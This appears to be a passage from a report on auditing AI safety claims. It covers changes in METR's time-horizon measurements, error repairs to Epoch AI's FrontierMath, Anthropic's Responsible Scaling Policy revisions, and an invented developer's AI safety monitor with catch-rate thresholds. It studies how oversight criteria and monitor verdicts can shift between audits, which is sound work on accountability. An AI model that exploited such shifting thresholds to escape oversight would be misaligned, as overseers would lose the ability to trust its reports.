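| Model | Old 50% time horizon | New 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
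| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

These are repeat measurements of the same models, so the changes come from the test and from chance. They also make progress look faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old measure and every 131 days on the new one. A reader who compared an old figure for one model with a new figure for another could badly misjudge how much the models differ.

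METR reduced this risk by publishing both sets of figures and investigating the cause. It ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and two of them did significantly better with the old software. Three models had very similar time horizons on the new tasks with either kind. METR concluded that the changes came mainly from the tasks and random variation, and less from the software.

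In March, METR corrected an error in how it calculates time horizons. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and an extra term in the calculation had made the curves too shallow. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models. Because the effect varied between models, METR had to recalculate the older figures rather than reduce them all by the same percentage. Its results page records the date of the correction.

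The research group Epoch AI had to make a larger repair to *FrontierMath*, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven.

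If all 19 of those faults had caused graders to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one. The real effect was probably smaller, but a rise in a model's score between versions could come partly or entirely from fixing the faults.

An earlier correction shows why auditors should keep their raw evidence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems found in January 2026. In one, the grading was wrong, so Epoch regraded the models' stored answers. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the stored answers couldn't be used, and Epoch reran only the models that had scored above 10% on that tier.

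The monitor's stored alerts and scores would be enough to apply a new scoring rule, but correcting a faulty incident would require running last year's version of the monitor again.

Publishing two sets of results takes more work and lets people quote whichever figure suits them. Auditors can limit the selective quoting by naming the main method before they see the results. They can stop using a method they know to be wrong, but should publish the size of the correction and recalculate earlier results where they can.

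### When the promise itself changes

A change in the criteria can reverse a verdict even if the developer does exactly what it did before. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is an example.

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model in training became at least as capable as one that required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard and those protections weren't yet in place. The pause would last "until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". GovAI describes the earlier policy more generally as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

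Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said this situation had not yet arisen. For models that could dramatically speed up research, Anthropic still promises a delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

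Suppose Anthropic trained a model that needed protection against theft by governments before that protection was in place, and its rivals did the same. This could have breached the old policy but could be acceptable under the new one, because this level of security is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning in a risk report. If its argument depended heavily on what rivals were doing, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the report.

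The old policy was less strict than it appeared. GovAI points out a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. GovAI replies that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. An auditor applying the old policy would have to check whether the footnote's conditions were met before calling a lowering of protections a breach. GovAI also notes that the existing protections stayed in place, so version 3.0 mainly weakened promises about future models.

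Smaller revisions can have the same effect. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and said the delay had allowed better testing. The policy it published at the same time extended the interval to six months, so evaluations completed on the same schedule would have been almost three months early.

Two audits in a row can also report "threshold not crossed" when the threshold itself has changed between them. In early February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic revised the wording again in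 April and July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Which criteria should the auditor use?

Suppose the invented developer lowers its promised catch rate from 90% to 80% between the two audits. By the method that gave a pass mark of 94.1% for the old promise, the new pass mark would be about 84.7%. The verdicts would then be:

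| Promise | First audit: 93% | Second audit: 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at least 90% | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Flag at least 80% | Pass | Pass |

If each report used only the criteria in force at the time, the published verdict would go from "inconclusive" to "pass" while the measured catch rate fell by 5 points. Readers would probably think the monitor had improved.

An auditor deciding whether a developer broke its promise should still use the criteria in force at the time. The developer couldn't have followed a rule that didn't exist yet, and it shouldn't be able to erase a breach by rewriting the rule later. When a policy changes partway through the year, the auditor should judge each decision by the version in force on the day of the decision. An audit of Anthropic for the year to the end of July 2026 would involve six versions of its policy.

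A customer deciding whether to rely on the monitor now will find the current criteria more useful, especially if the old ones contained a mistake. But an auditor who used only the current criteria would make it too easy for a developer to avoid a bad finding by lowering its standards. On the other hand, GovAI reasonably argues in Anthropic's case that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company won't follow. Reporting verdicts under both the old and current criteria would let a developer revise its policy without hiding what it had given up.

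To compare two rounds, the auditor should apply the same criteria to both. If the criteria have changed, the auditor could report verdicts under both the old and new criteria for at least one round, and state whether each changed criterion became stricter, weaker or just different. This would add little work if only a few criteria had changed.

The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises may not check whether a new version of its policy makes weaker promises than the last. Anthropic says the review will cover compliance with the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the board had approved version 3.0 and that the company had published it on time, without comparing its promises with those in the previous version.

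Auditors can apply old criteria to new conduct only if the old criteria were clear enough. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it had planned for more capable models. An auditor might have to report that they can't reach a verdict on those standards under the old policy.
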